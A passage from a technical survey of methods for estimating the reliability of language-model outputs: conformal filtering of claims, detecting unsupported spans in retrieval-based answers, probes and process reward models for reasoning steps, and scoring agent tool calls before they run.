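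|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | Yes | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 | Yes | 0.90 | Keep | Delete |
| Berlin Brandenburg Airport opened in 2019 | No | 0.85 | Keep | Delete |
| The river Spree flows through Berlin | Yes | 0.80 | Keep | Delete |
| Berlin hosted the 1932 Summer Olympics | No | 0.60 | Delete | Delete |

At $\alpha=0.2$ the filter keeps the false airport claim. This does not break the guarantee, which allows up to one filtered brief in five to contain a false claim. At $\alpha=0.1$ the filter removes both false claims, but also two of the three true ones. At $\alpha=0.05$ the formula gives $k=10$, but there are only nine labelled briefs, so the program would have to delete every claim. The company would need at least 19 labelled briefs to set a threshold at this level.

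### The price in deleted claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five sampled answers contained it, breaking ties with GPT-4's stated confidence.

| Dataset | Gain in answers without a false claim | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | from about 25% to 80% | about half |
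| Search questions | about 15 percentage points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 15 percentage points | about 10% |

The method removed around half of the claims from most biographies, rather than emptying a few difficult answers. One journalist's biography lost the date of birth and an award nomination but kept the outline of the career. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) points out that the quality of what remains depends on how well the scores separate true from false claims and on how many claims were false before filtering. Better scores therefore keep more true claims under the same guarantee.

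The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new answers. With about 25 calibration answers, the share of filtered answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across calibration sets, so a company aiming for 80% could easily end up with 71%. More labelled answers would reduce this variation.

### When new cases differ

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration answers and the new answer is equally likely. A threshold calibrated on biographies of famous people therefore has no guarantee for biographies of obscure people, and a new version of the model can also invalidate the guarantee. If a language model labelled the calibration claims, the guarantee covers only claims that the same labelling process would mark as false.

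Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over prompts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the training data. Better results on well-known subjects can offset these failures in the average, so someone who asks only about obscure subjects may get correct answers less often than the guarantee states. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the guarantee also holds within different groups of prompts.

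Long reports raise another difficulty, because the guarantee fails if even one false claim remains. If each of 100 retained claims had an independent 99% chance of being true, the whole report would be free of errors only 37% of the time. *IntroConformal* (2026), which concerns models that describe images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those kept:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false claims kept}}{\text{claims kept}}\right]\le\alpha$$

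This guarantee is easier to achieve in a long text, but it is weaker. With $\alpha=0.05$, a report with 100 retained claims could contain five false ones on average. That may be acceptable in a background briefing but not in a list of drug doses.

Basic filtering can also damage an argument by deleting a premise and keeping the conclusion that depends on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires the remaining claims to form a consistent chain of reasoning and uses a graph of which claims follow from which. Someone has to supply that graph, and correct dependencies may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies a calibrated threshold while sampling the answer, which favours whole answers whose claims score well together. This gave more useful results than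 filtering afterwards, especially when the claims depended strongly on one another.

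## How is a claim scored when it rests on what a tool returned?

An agent that writes a report from search results and files relies on text it did not write, and its claims can fail in three ways. A travel brief, for example, might state the year Berlin Brandenburg Airport opened. The correct year is 2020.

| Failure | Text of the retrieved page | Claim in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | "Opened in 2019" | It opened in 2019 |
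| The model misreads the source | "Planned for 2012, opened in 2020" | It opened in 2012 |
| The source does not support the claim | A list of the airport's shops | It opened in 2019 |

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful if the retrieved text implies it and factual if it is true. The first claim in the table is faithful but false. A claim can also be true but unfaithful, for example if the model reads only the list of shops and gives the year 2020 from memory.

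### Copying a false source

Suppose that without any page, the model would give "2020" a probability of 0.90 and "2019" a probability of 0.05. If a search then returns the page with the wrong year, the model may copy "2019" with a probability of 0.97. Sampling more answers would not help much, because every sample starts from the same page.

Correct sources also raise the probability of an answer, though not always. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. Adding the documents significantly raised the answer's average log probability in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set.

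A low probability indicates missing support only if the retrieved text constrains the answer, as Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, show. They had four open models change one detail in an answer so that the retrieved passages no longer supported it. Perplexity separated these answers from supported ones of similar length with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. They then gave the models only one passage and judged the answers they wrote naturally. In two combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20, so unsupported answers usually had higher probabilities than supported ones. The models had often filled the gap from memory. With a second passage, the AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both cases. (The figure of 0.20 rests on only seven supported answers.)

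The planted errors were probably easier to detect because the instructions forced the model away from the answer it would otherwise have written. On natural errors in RAGTruth, an outside collection, perplexity scored only 0.58 on average. *INTRYGUE* (2026) also found that the highest token entropy in an answer barely separated supported from unsupported answers in RAGTruth.

### Reading the answer with and without the source

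RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) contains answers, summaries and descriptions of data written by six language models, together with the source texts. Human annotators marked every span that contradicts the source or has no basis in it. The labels therefore measure faithfulness to the source, so a true statement counts as an error if it is missing from the source.

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, detect such spans by running the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The answer's tokens are the same both times, so any difference in their hidden states comes from the source:

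$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Supported tokens should change in a more coherent way than unsupported ones. But a token can also depend on the source indirectly. If a brief takes the year 2020 from a page and later adds that the airport has been open for six years, "six" follows from the earlier sentence. A second feature therefore subtracts the changes in earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to each earlier token $j$:

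$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A small trained network turns both vectors into a score for the token. The method needs only the answer's text, so it can score answers from closed models.

The last stage smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* counted 13,277 false spans in RAGTruth, with a median length of five tokens and a mean of 9.4. The next token is false 90.2% of the time after a false token and 0.6% of the time after a supported one. In that study, a network that processed 33 features per token in sequence reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that scored each token separately.

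Furumai and colleagues set a probability that neighbouring tokens share a label, and combine it with the tokens' raw scores. If this probability is 0.9, three tokens scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 probably belong to one false span, so the middle score rises to 0.90. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the middle one falls to 0.10.

These results are for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B reading the answers. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.05, the share of false tokens.

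| Detector | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Probe on hidden states, with the source only | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| RAGLens, the best rival | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| CORTEX, difference $\Delta h$ only | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| With the correction for earlier tokens | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| With smoothing as well | 0.94 | 0.59 |

With the two other reading models, the full method reached 0.92 and 0.93. The competing methods' scores appear to be unsmoothed, and smoothing accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.03 AUROC lead over RAGLens. The contrast between the two readings therefore adds less than that lead suggests, although the correction for earlier tokens clearly improves precision.

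Smoothing can also hide short errors, and about one false span in ten is a single token. The token-level experiments set the probability that adjacent tokens share a label at 0.993. If one token scored 0.999 for being false in a long run of tokens scored 0.1, the method's formula would lower its score to about 0.06. A single wrong digit in an otherwise accurate paragraph could therefore go undetected.

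Other results on the same collection are much less favourable to hidden states. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* reports that linear probes on the hidden states of two of the models that wrote the texts reached only 0.54 and 0.57. That test included summaries and data descriptions and used only each model's own outputs, which may explain part of the gap.

### Finding the evidence for each word

A reader checking a flagged word also needs to know where to look in the source. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) hides one token of the answer at a time. A small model produces a vector for the gap and compares it with the vector of every source token. The closest source token is the proposed evidence. If even that token is not similar enough, the method marks the hidden token as unsupported.

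On RAGTruth's question-answering part, the new method caught 82.7% of the false text (measured in characters), but only 40.9% of what it flagged was false. LettuceDetect, which classifies tokens directly, caught 62.1%, and 66.9% of what it flagged was false. On news summaries, the new method caught only 38.0% of the false text.

In a manual check of 700 words, the method was much better at detecting invented content than misreadings of the source. It misjudged 12 of the 71 words that had no basis in the source and 32 of the 41 that contradicted it. According to one passage about American employment law, the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees, but the answer gives "twenty or more". Such errors are probably hard to detect because the words around the wrong number match the source closely.

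The passage in this example is wrong, because the act covers employers with 15 or more employees. An answer that copied it accurately would still have passed every faithfulness test.

### From support to truth

To estimate whether a claim is true, Fadeeva and colleagues treat supported and unsupported claims separately:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

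A trained model called AlignScore estimates how likely it is that the source supports the claim. For long answers, the second factor in the first term is the product of the claim's token probabilities with the source in the prompt. The second factor in the second term is the same product with the source left out of the prompt, because an unsupported claim must come from the model's memory. Labelled examples then calibrate the two products separately.

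In the airport example, suppose AlignScore gives 0.95. Before calibration, the false claim scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.92, so the standard version misses it. Using the probability without the source in both terms would lower the score to 0.05. But that version would also reject a correct report that the airport closed yesterday, because the model could not have memorized such recent news.

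To test false sources, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors. In another test, they replaced half with unrelated passages. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for short answers by Llama 3B, where 0 is no better than random.

| Score | Unrelated passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (support only) | 0.23 | −0.03 |
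| Probability with the source | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Probability without the source | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Combined method | 0.55 | 0.48 |

When the sources contained false facts, measuring support was no better than guessing. A claim's probability without the source then worked best for judging supported claims. Semantic entropy still worked fairly well, possibly because half of the passages were still correct and the model's answers varied between the correct and false versions. A single false source would not cause that variation.

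The test on long answers is less informative. Models were prompted to take half their claims from the retrieved text and half from their own knowledge. This probably produced more unsupported claims than a normal research task would, and favoured a method that handles such claims separately. Even so, the method's area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3B was only 0.14, compared with 0.12 for asking the model whether its claim was true.

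### A research agent that reports its confidence

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that estimates its confidence while it gathers evidence. A planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher writes search queries for each. The researcher then thinks, searches and reads in a loop. After consulting a source, it outputs a confidence value from a component trained together with the model. If the evidence seems insufficient, it searches again. A writer then composes the report from the researcher's notes.

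In one published run, the agent looked up the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. Its confidence was 3 (apparently out of 10) after the first search and 8 after it opened a result listing three principles. Its confidence then fell to 5 after another search and rose to 6 after it opened a second page. The jump from 3 to 8 had little justification, because the first page contained only the sentence the agent had already seen in the search results.

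The evaluation used separate benchmarks for the researcher and the whole system. Most of the models compared date from 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions (accuracy) | 61.6% | 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| xBench-DeepSearch, research questions (normalised calibration error) | 0.34 | 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet |
| DeepResearch Bench, reports (quality score) | 34.1 | 48.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research |

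None of these tests measures whether a report's high-confidence claims are true more often than its low-confidence ones. The calibration test covers answers to questions, and the calibration error is still large. For reports, Yuan and colleagues offer only case studies, in which confidence was higher for quantitative facts than for speculative or policy topics. The confidence value also applies to the researcher's conclusion rather than to the final text, which GPT-4o writes, so it does not change if GPT-4o misreads the notes.

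### Search tools and code tools

A tool's effect on a model's confidence seems to depend on the kind of feedback the tool returns. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

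| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback from each tool. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search almost always returns something, and the model may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

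The experiment does not separate the effect of the tool type from that of the question type, because all the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical. The code tool's benefit is also modest, since an average confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence.

Training can reduce the problem, but the choice of reward matters. The simplest version gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome. A wrong answer with zero confidence then earns 0, as much as a correct answer with zero confidence, so the model can do fairly well by failing openly. This version cut the 3B model's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The team's alternative guarantees that any correct answer earns more than any wrong one:

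$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if correct}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive constants. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5% and calibration error fell to 0.30. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The study covered only short answers by models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

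## Can one step of reasoning or planning be judged from inside the model?

A step of reasoning is often harder to check than a factual claim, because it may be a calculation, a choice of method or part of a plan that no document mentions. Researchers therefore judge the step against the rest of the reasoning and the known answer to the task, and train probes to predict that judgment from the model's internal states. On short written solutions, such probes detect faulty steps about as well as checking models hundreds of times their size. But they have done poorly at finding the step where a long chain of reasoning goes wrong.

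### Where a step ends and what makes it correct

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instructs a model to write each step on its own line and include the result. Models that reason at length before answering cannot be told to use this format, so for them it treats every sentence as a step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at blank lines and merges neighbouring blocks until each step has at least 400 tokens. None of these methods can score reasoning that a model does not write out.

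A step can be correct in two senses. It is locally valid if it contains no error, given what came before, and recoverable if the model can still reach the right answer from there. To measure recoverability, researchers cut the reasoning off after the step, have the model continue several times, and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the right answer.

A step can look valid but lead to a failed plan. One of Ni and colleagues' planning tasks asks for a 14-day trip with seven days in Zurich from day 1, four in Tallinn and five in Istanbul. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each of the two flight days counts for both cities. The paper's example answer puts Zurich on days 1 to 7, Tallinn on days 8 to 11 and Istanbul on days 12 to 14. The Tallinn step looks valid because there is a direct flight and the stay has the right length, but it leaves too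 few days for Istanbul, so the plan can succeed only if the model goes back and changes the Tallinn dates. A solution can also contain an invalid step and still end correctly because the model notices the mistake.

### Process reward models

The established way to score steps is with a process reward model, a separate language model trained to rate a partial solution after each step. Its training labels come from people who mark each step, from another language model, or from rollouts, which are continuations generated from the partial solution. Rollouts take a lot of compute, since running eight after each of ten steps means generating 80 continuations to label one solution. What the scores mean also depends on the source of the labels, because human labels usually record whether the step itself is valid, while rollouts measure whether the model can still reach a correct answer from there.

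The process reward models in Ni and colleagues' comparison have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a user has to run one alongside the model that writes the solution. Most such models are trained on mathematics and do less well on other subjects.

### A small probe instead of a second model

ReProbe replaces the second language model with a network of fewer than 10 million parameters. The network is built much like the uncertainty heads described earlier, but it outputs the probability that a step is correct. One version reads the same kinds of attention weights and next-token scores as those heads, and another reads the hidden states from all layers.

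The training data consists of about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. A language model labels every step after seeing the problem and its reference answer. In one setting the labeller is DeepSeek-R1, and in the other it is the same model that wrote the solutions. Even the second setting needs problems with known answers. (The paper puts the cost of labelling with DeepSeek-R1 at about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.)

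DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from a standard mathematics set and on 87% to 99% in smaller samples from other tasks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps by Qwen3-8B, averaged over the datasets in each subject.

| Score | Mathematics | Planning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
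| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ReProbe, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Token probabilities and semantic entropy are only slightly better than guessing. ReProbe nearly matches the best process reward model on mathematics and beats it on the other two subjects, although it was trained only on mathematics. The version trained on Qwen's own labels does at least as well as the one trained on DeepSeek's, so the probe is probably not just reproducing DeepSeek's labelling mistakes. About half of the planning steps are wrong, which makes the high planning scores less impressive.

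Averaged over all eight datasets, ReProbe scored higher than the best process reward model on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B but lower on Phi-4 (0.45 against 0.47) and Qwen3-32B (0.59 against 0.61). Each probe works only with the model it was trained on. ReProbe's main advantage is speed. It scored 500 solutions in about 14 seconds, while the larger process reward models took from 34 seconds to almost six minutes.

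Better step scores only modestly improved the choice among complete answers. Qwen3-8B solved 59.8% of the tasks with a single attempt. Picking from five or ten attempts raised this to 62.8% with the best version of ReProbe and 61.5% with the best process reward model, while a perfect choice would have given 72.1%. For Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning, ReProbe did no better than the product of token probabilities, at 60.6% each. The scores helped more during generation, when the program used them to keep the five best partial solutions after each step. This gave 76.6% accuracy on seven of the datasets with ReProbe and 71.6% with the best process reward model.

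### Scores left over from post-training

Rollouts are rarely practical for agents, because a program cannot return to the state before an agent sent an email or deleted a file. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both rollouts and step labels by comparing two versions of the same model. Developers usually finish training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version, called the reference model. The differences between the two versions' token probabilities therefore contain information about which tokens led to reward.

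Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the next token. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect after writing $a$, $V(s)$ is the value of the situation before that choice (both include the penalty), and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this training objective has the probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the score, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage:

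$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

$Q$ already averages over whatever a tool or user might reply, so the formula holds for agents without a model of their surroundings.

Suppose a travel agent's next token begins a flight search, and the trained model gives it a probability of 0.60 and the reference model 0.20. With $\beta=1$, the token scores $\log 3=1.10$. A token with a probability of 0.95 in both models scores 0, and one with a probability of 0.60 in the reference model and 0.30 in the trained model scores −0.69. A step's score can then be, for example, the mean, minimum or maximum of its token scores. The sum is less suitable because the trained model's own tokens score above zero on average, so longer outputs would tend to score higher.

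In one customer-service run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a booking. The trained model gave its correct tool calls low log probabilities, probably because tool names are rarer than ordinary words. The progress advantage was still positive for these calls because the reference model gave them even lower probabilities.

Most of the tests concern whole runs. When Oh and colleagues used the score to choose one of eight attempts, the average success rate over four agent benchmarks was 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random choice. Choosing with any of the competing scores gave at most 33.6% and 55.8%, respectively. When the score was used to predict whether a run had succeeded, its AUROC across four models was 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the retail runs from their text,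 did better than the score for three of the four models.

These results are optimistic, because the team tried 25 rules for combining token and step scores and reported the best one for each setting. With one rule for all the success-prediction tests, the method's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.6 to 3.8, though only the Claude judge ranked higher. That rule was also the one that had done best on those same tests.

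The formula also assumes that the reference is the version of the model that reinforcement learning started from. Developers rarely release that version, so most of the experiments used the base model, which has had no post-training. To measure the effect of this substitution, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle game, and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Every chosen attempt succeeded when the score used the true reference, but with the base model the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random choice.

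There is less evidence about single steps. In retail runs, the average step scores of successful and failed runs were similar until near the end. In airline runs they differed from the start, so the score may partly reflect how hard the task is rather than how good each step is. Oh and colleagues also used the lowest-scoring step to locate the decisive error in an agent run, which is a harder problem.

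### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Hidden states contain a fairly clear signal of whether a whole chain of reasoning is right. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, and checks whether the difference is closer to the average for past successes or for past failures. This method correctly classified 81% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 2024 mathematics competition, but it does not indicate where a wrong solution failed.

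In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can find that place. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, with long reasoning, on hard mathematics problems. Let $V_t$ be the share of rollouts after step $t$ that reach the right answer. They define the failing step as the first one after which this share never again exceeds 0.1 in the rest of the chain:

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'},\qquad t_{\text{fail}}=\min\{t: V_t^*\le 0.1\}$$

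Here is an invented chain of five steps with eight rollouts at each point. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct rollouts, $V_t$ | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best value from here on, $V_t^*$ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is step 4. Step 2 does not count, even though all its rollouts failed, because the model could still reach the answer after step 3.

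Only some wrong chains have a failing step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, about 56% of wrong chains were already below the threshold at step 0, probably because the problem was too hard for the model. Another 5% stayed above the threshold to the end and were near misses that another attempt might fix. The remaining 39% had a failing step, typically about 70% of the way through.

Because failing steps tend to come late, the probes had to beat a rule that uses only the length of the chain. For a chain of $L$ steps, the rule predicts step $f(L-1)$, rounded to the nearest whole number, where $f$ is a fraction fitted on other problems. With $f=0.75$ and 13 steps, it predicts step 9. The table shows how often each method's prediction was within two steps of the failing step.

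| Model | What the probe learned to predict | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | The failing step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B | The share of correct rollouts | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| 4B | Whether the final answer is right | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| 8B | The share of correct rollouts | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe trained directly on failing steps did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five such probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With a different weighting in training, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the failing step beyond the length of the chain.

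A flaw in the data may have hidden more of the signal. The software stored hidden states from positions up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the chains, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step. Subhnil and colleagues consider the label noise the more serious problem.

A probe that predicts whether a chain will end correctly can also miss the chains that most need attention. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81. Yet it rated 81% of the wrong chains with a failing step as at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of the near misses. A probe trained partly on rollouts used the same hidden states but gave the near misses higher scores than the chains with a failing step.

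The negative result is compatible with ReProbe's success because the tasks are very different. ReProbe predicts local validity, and its test pools steps from many solutions, so a probe can score better by recognising hard problems. Finding a failing step requires comparing steps within one chain. The texts also differ in length. In Ni and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-8B's whole solutions to the MATH problems averaged 204 tokens, about half the minimum length of a single step in the later study. Ni and colleagues did not compare ReProbe with a rule based on a step's position, so position could explain part of its results, especially in planning, where one early mistake can make many later steps wrong.

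## Can a tool call be judged before it runs?

An agent's software can score a tool call before deciding whether to run it, block it or ask the user. A call is easier to check than a step of reasoning because it has a fixed format and often only one correct form. On simple requests, the better scoring methods separate right calls from wrong ones with AUROCs between about 0.75 and 0.95. The results are weaker on longer agent tasks and on code.

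### What can be wrong with a call

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight to Berlin on 14 May. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues counted the errors Qwen3-8B made on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with reference answers. The last column of the table shows how often the model made each kind of error. A dash means that they did not count that kind separately.

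| Error | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | A bracket is missing | 0.1% |
| Wrong data type | The number of passengers is text instead of a number | 4.1% |
| Invented tool or argument name | The call names a tool that does not exist | 0.4% |
| Missing argument | The call has no date | 0.1% |
| Wrong value | The date is 15 May | 5.5% |
| Wrong tool | The agent changes an old booking instead of making a new one | – |
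| Unneeded call | The agent searches the web for the capital of Germany | 0.9% |
| Missing call | The agent reports a booking it never made | – |

An ordinary program can catch the first four errors by comparing the call with the tool's definition. Wrong values and unneeded calls, which made up more than half of Qwen3-8B's errors, usually pass such a check. A missing call has no tokens, so there are no token probabilities to score.

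### Token probabilities inside a call

A function call leaves the model little choice of wording, so its token probabilities are much higher than in prose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.97 across eight open models, compared with 0.71 when they answered questions in ordinary language. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added a year, which the function does not accept. Nearly every token had a probability close to 1. The few exceptions included the word "year", where the error begins, and a harmless choice between two kinds of quotation mark.

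Sampling more calls did not expose this error, because all the samples meant the same as the original. Over four tasks combined, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, and the product of the token probabilities had 0.76. Counting calls that differ only in argument order as the same raised the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.74. The product also did best on the SALT benchmark, where each answer again has only one correct wording.

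Ye and colleagues then kept only the tokens where the model chooses a function, an argument or a value, and dropped those that the format dictates, such as the equals sign after an argument's name. The AUROC rose only to 0.78, not a statistically significant gain, but the calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091. In the task that offered several functions and required several calls, using this score to refuse the least certain 30% of requests raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86%.

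How sure a program should be before it runs a call depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct call is worth 1, a wrong call costs $c$ and doing nothing is worth 0. A call with probability $p$ of being correct is then worth running if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to calls by three Llama models. The threshold is 0.9 if a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and 0.1 if it does only a ninth as much.

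The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. When $p$ was the product of the token probabilities and the threshold was 0.9, Llama 3 8B lost an average of 0.32 per request, so an agent that never acted would have done better. Using a trained classifier that compares the finished call with what the model's earlier layers would have written gained only 0.02. The product was overconfident in this test but underconfident on Ye and colleagues' benchmark, so a threshold for calls may not transfer between tasks either.

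### Probes that read the call

Probes can score both spans and tool calls. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses three vectors from the model's last layer: the state at the first token of the function name, the average state over the arguments, and the state at the closing bracket. A two-layer network turns them into a probability that the call is wrong.

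The tasks came from Glaive, a public collection of tool-using conversations, and needed calculators for arithmetic, finance, health, carbon footprints and shopping. The probe was most accurate on GPT-OSS-20B, at 86.4%. About 76% of that model's calls were correct, so accepting every call would have given an accuracy of about 76%. The sampling method in the table generates three calls and checks whether they agree.

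| Model | Accuracy if every call is accepted | Accuracy of the probe | Wrong calls caught by the probe | Wrong calls caught by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 45% |

On Qwen 7B, the probe was less accurate than accepting every call, and only 34% of its flags were right. Sampling was about 94% accurate on all three models. Healy and colleagues report that their probe has higher recall, but that figure averages over right and wrong calls. Sampling caught more of the wrong calls on two of the three models. The probe's advantage is that it needs no extra generation.

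The probe's results for GPT-OSS and Llama may include training examples, because they cover all 2,411 calls the team collected, even though only a fifth were set aside for testing. The two methods also may not have scored the same calls, since the sampling results for Llama and Qwen imply a smaller share of wrong calls than the probe's results do.

Yeats and colleagues tested probes on 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, leaving the least accurate models out of the main analysis. For every fifth layer, they trained a separate linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the call. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models of about 8 billion. Probes worked best on middle to late layers, so Healy and colleagues' choice of the last layer may have made their probe somewhat less accurate.

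Call perplexity averaged 0.80 on the large models but only 0.62 on the small ones. Ye and colleagues got 0.75 from an equivalent score on Python requests from the same benchmark, using other models and excluding unparseable output. The probes' lead over token probabilities may therefore depend a good deal on the setup.

Probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data. Yeats and colleagues trained some probes on wrong values, missing arguments and malformed calls, then tested them on unneeded calls, invented names and wrong data types. Many still had an AUROC above 0.75. Performance dropped more when the dataset changed. Probes for wrong values scored 0.92 to 0.98 when trained and tested on Glaive, but at best 0.70 to 0.75 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

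An AUROC above 0.80 still allows many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, a program also had to flag about 34% of the correct calls by the large models and 50% to 60% of those by the small ones. If one call in ten were wrong, fewer than a quarter of the flagged calls by a large model would be wrong. These estimates are rough because each model's test set had about 225 responses, of which only around 20 to 37 were wrong.

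### Does the task need a tool at all?

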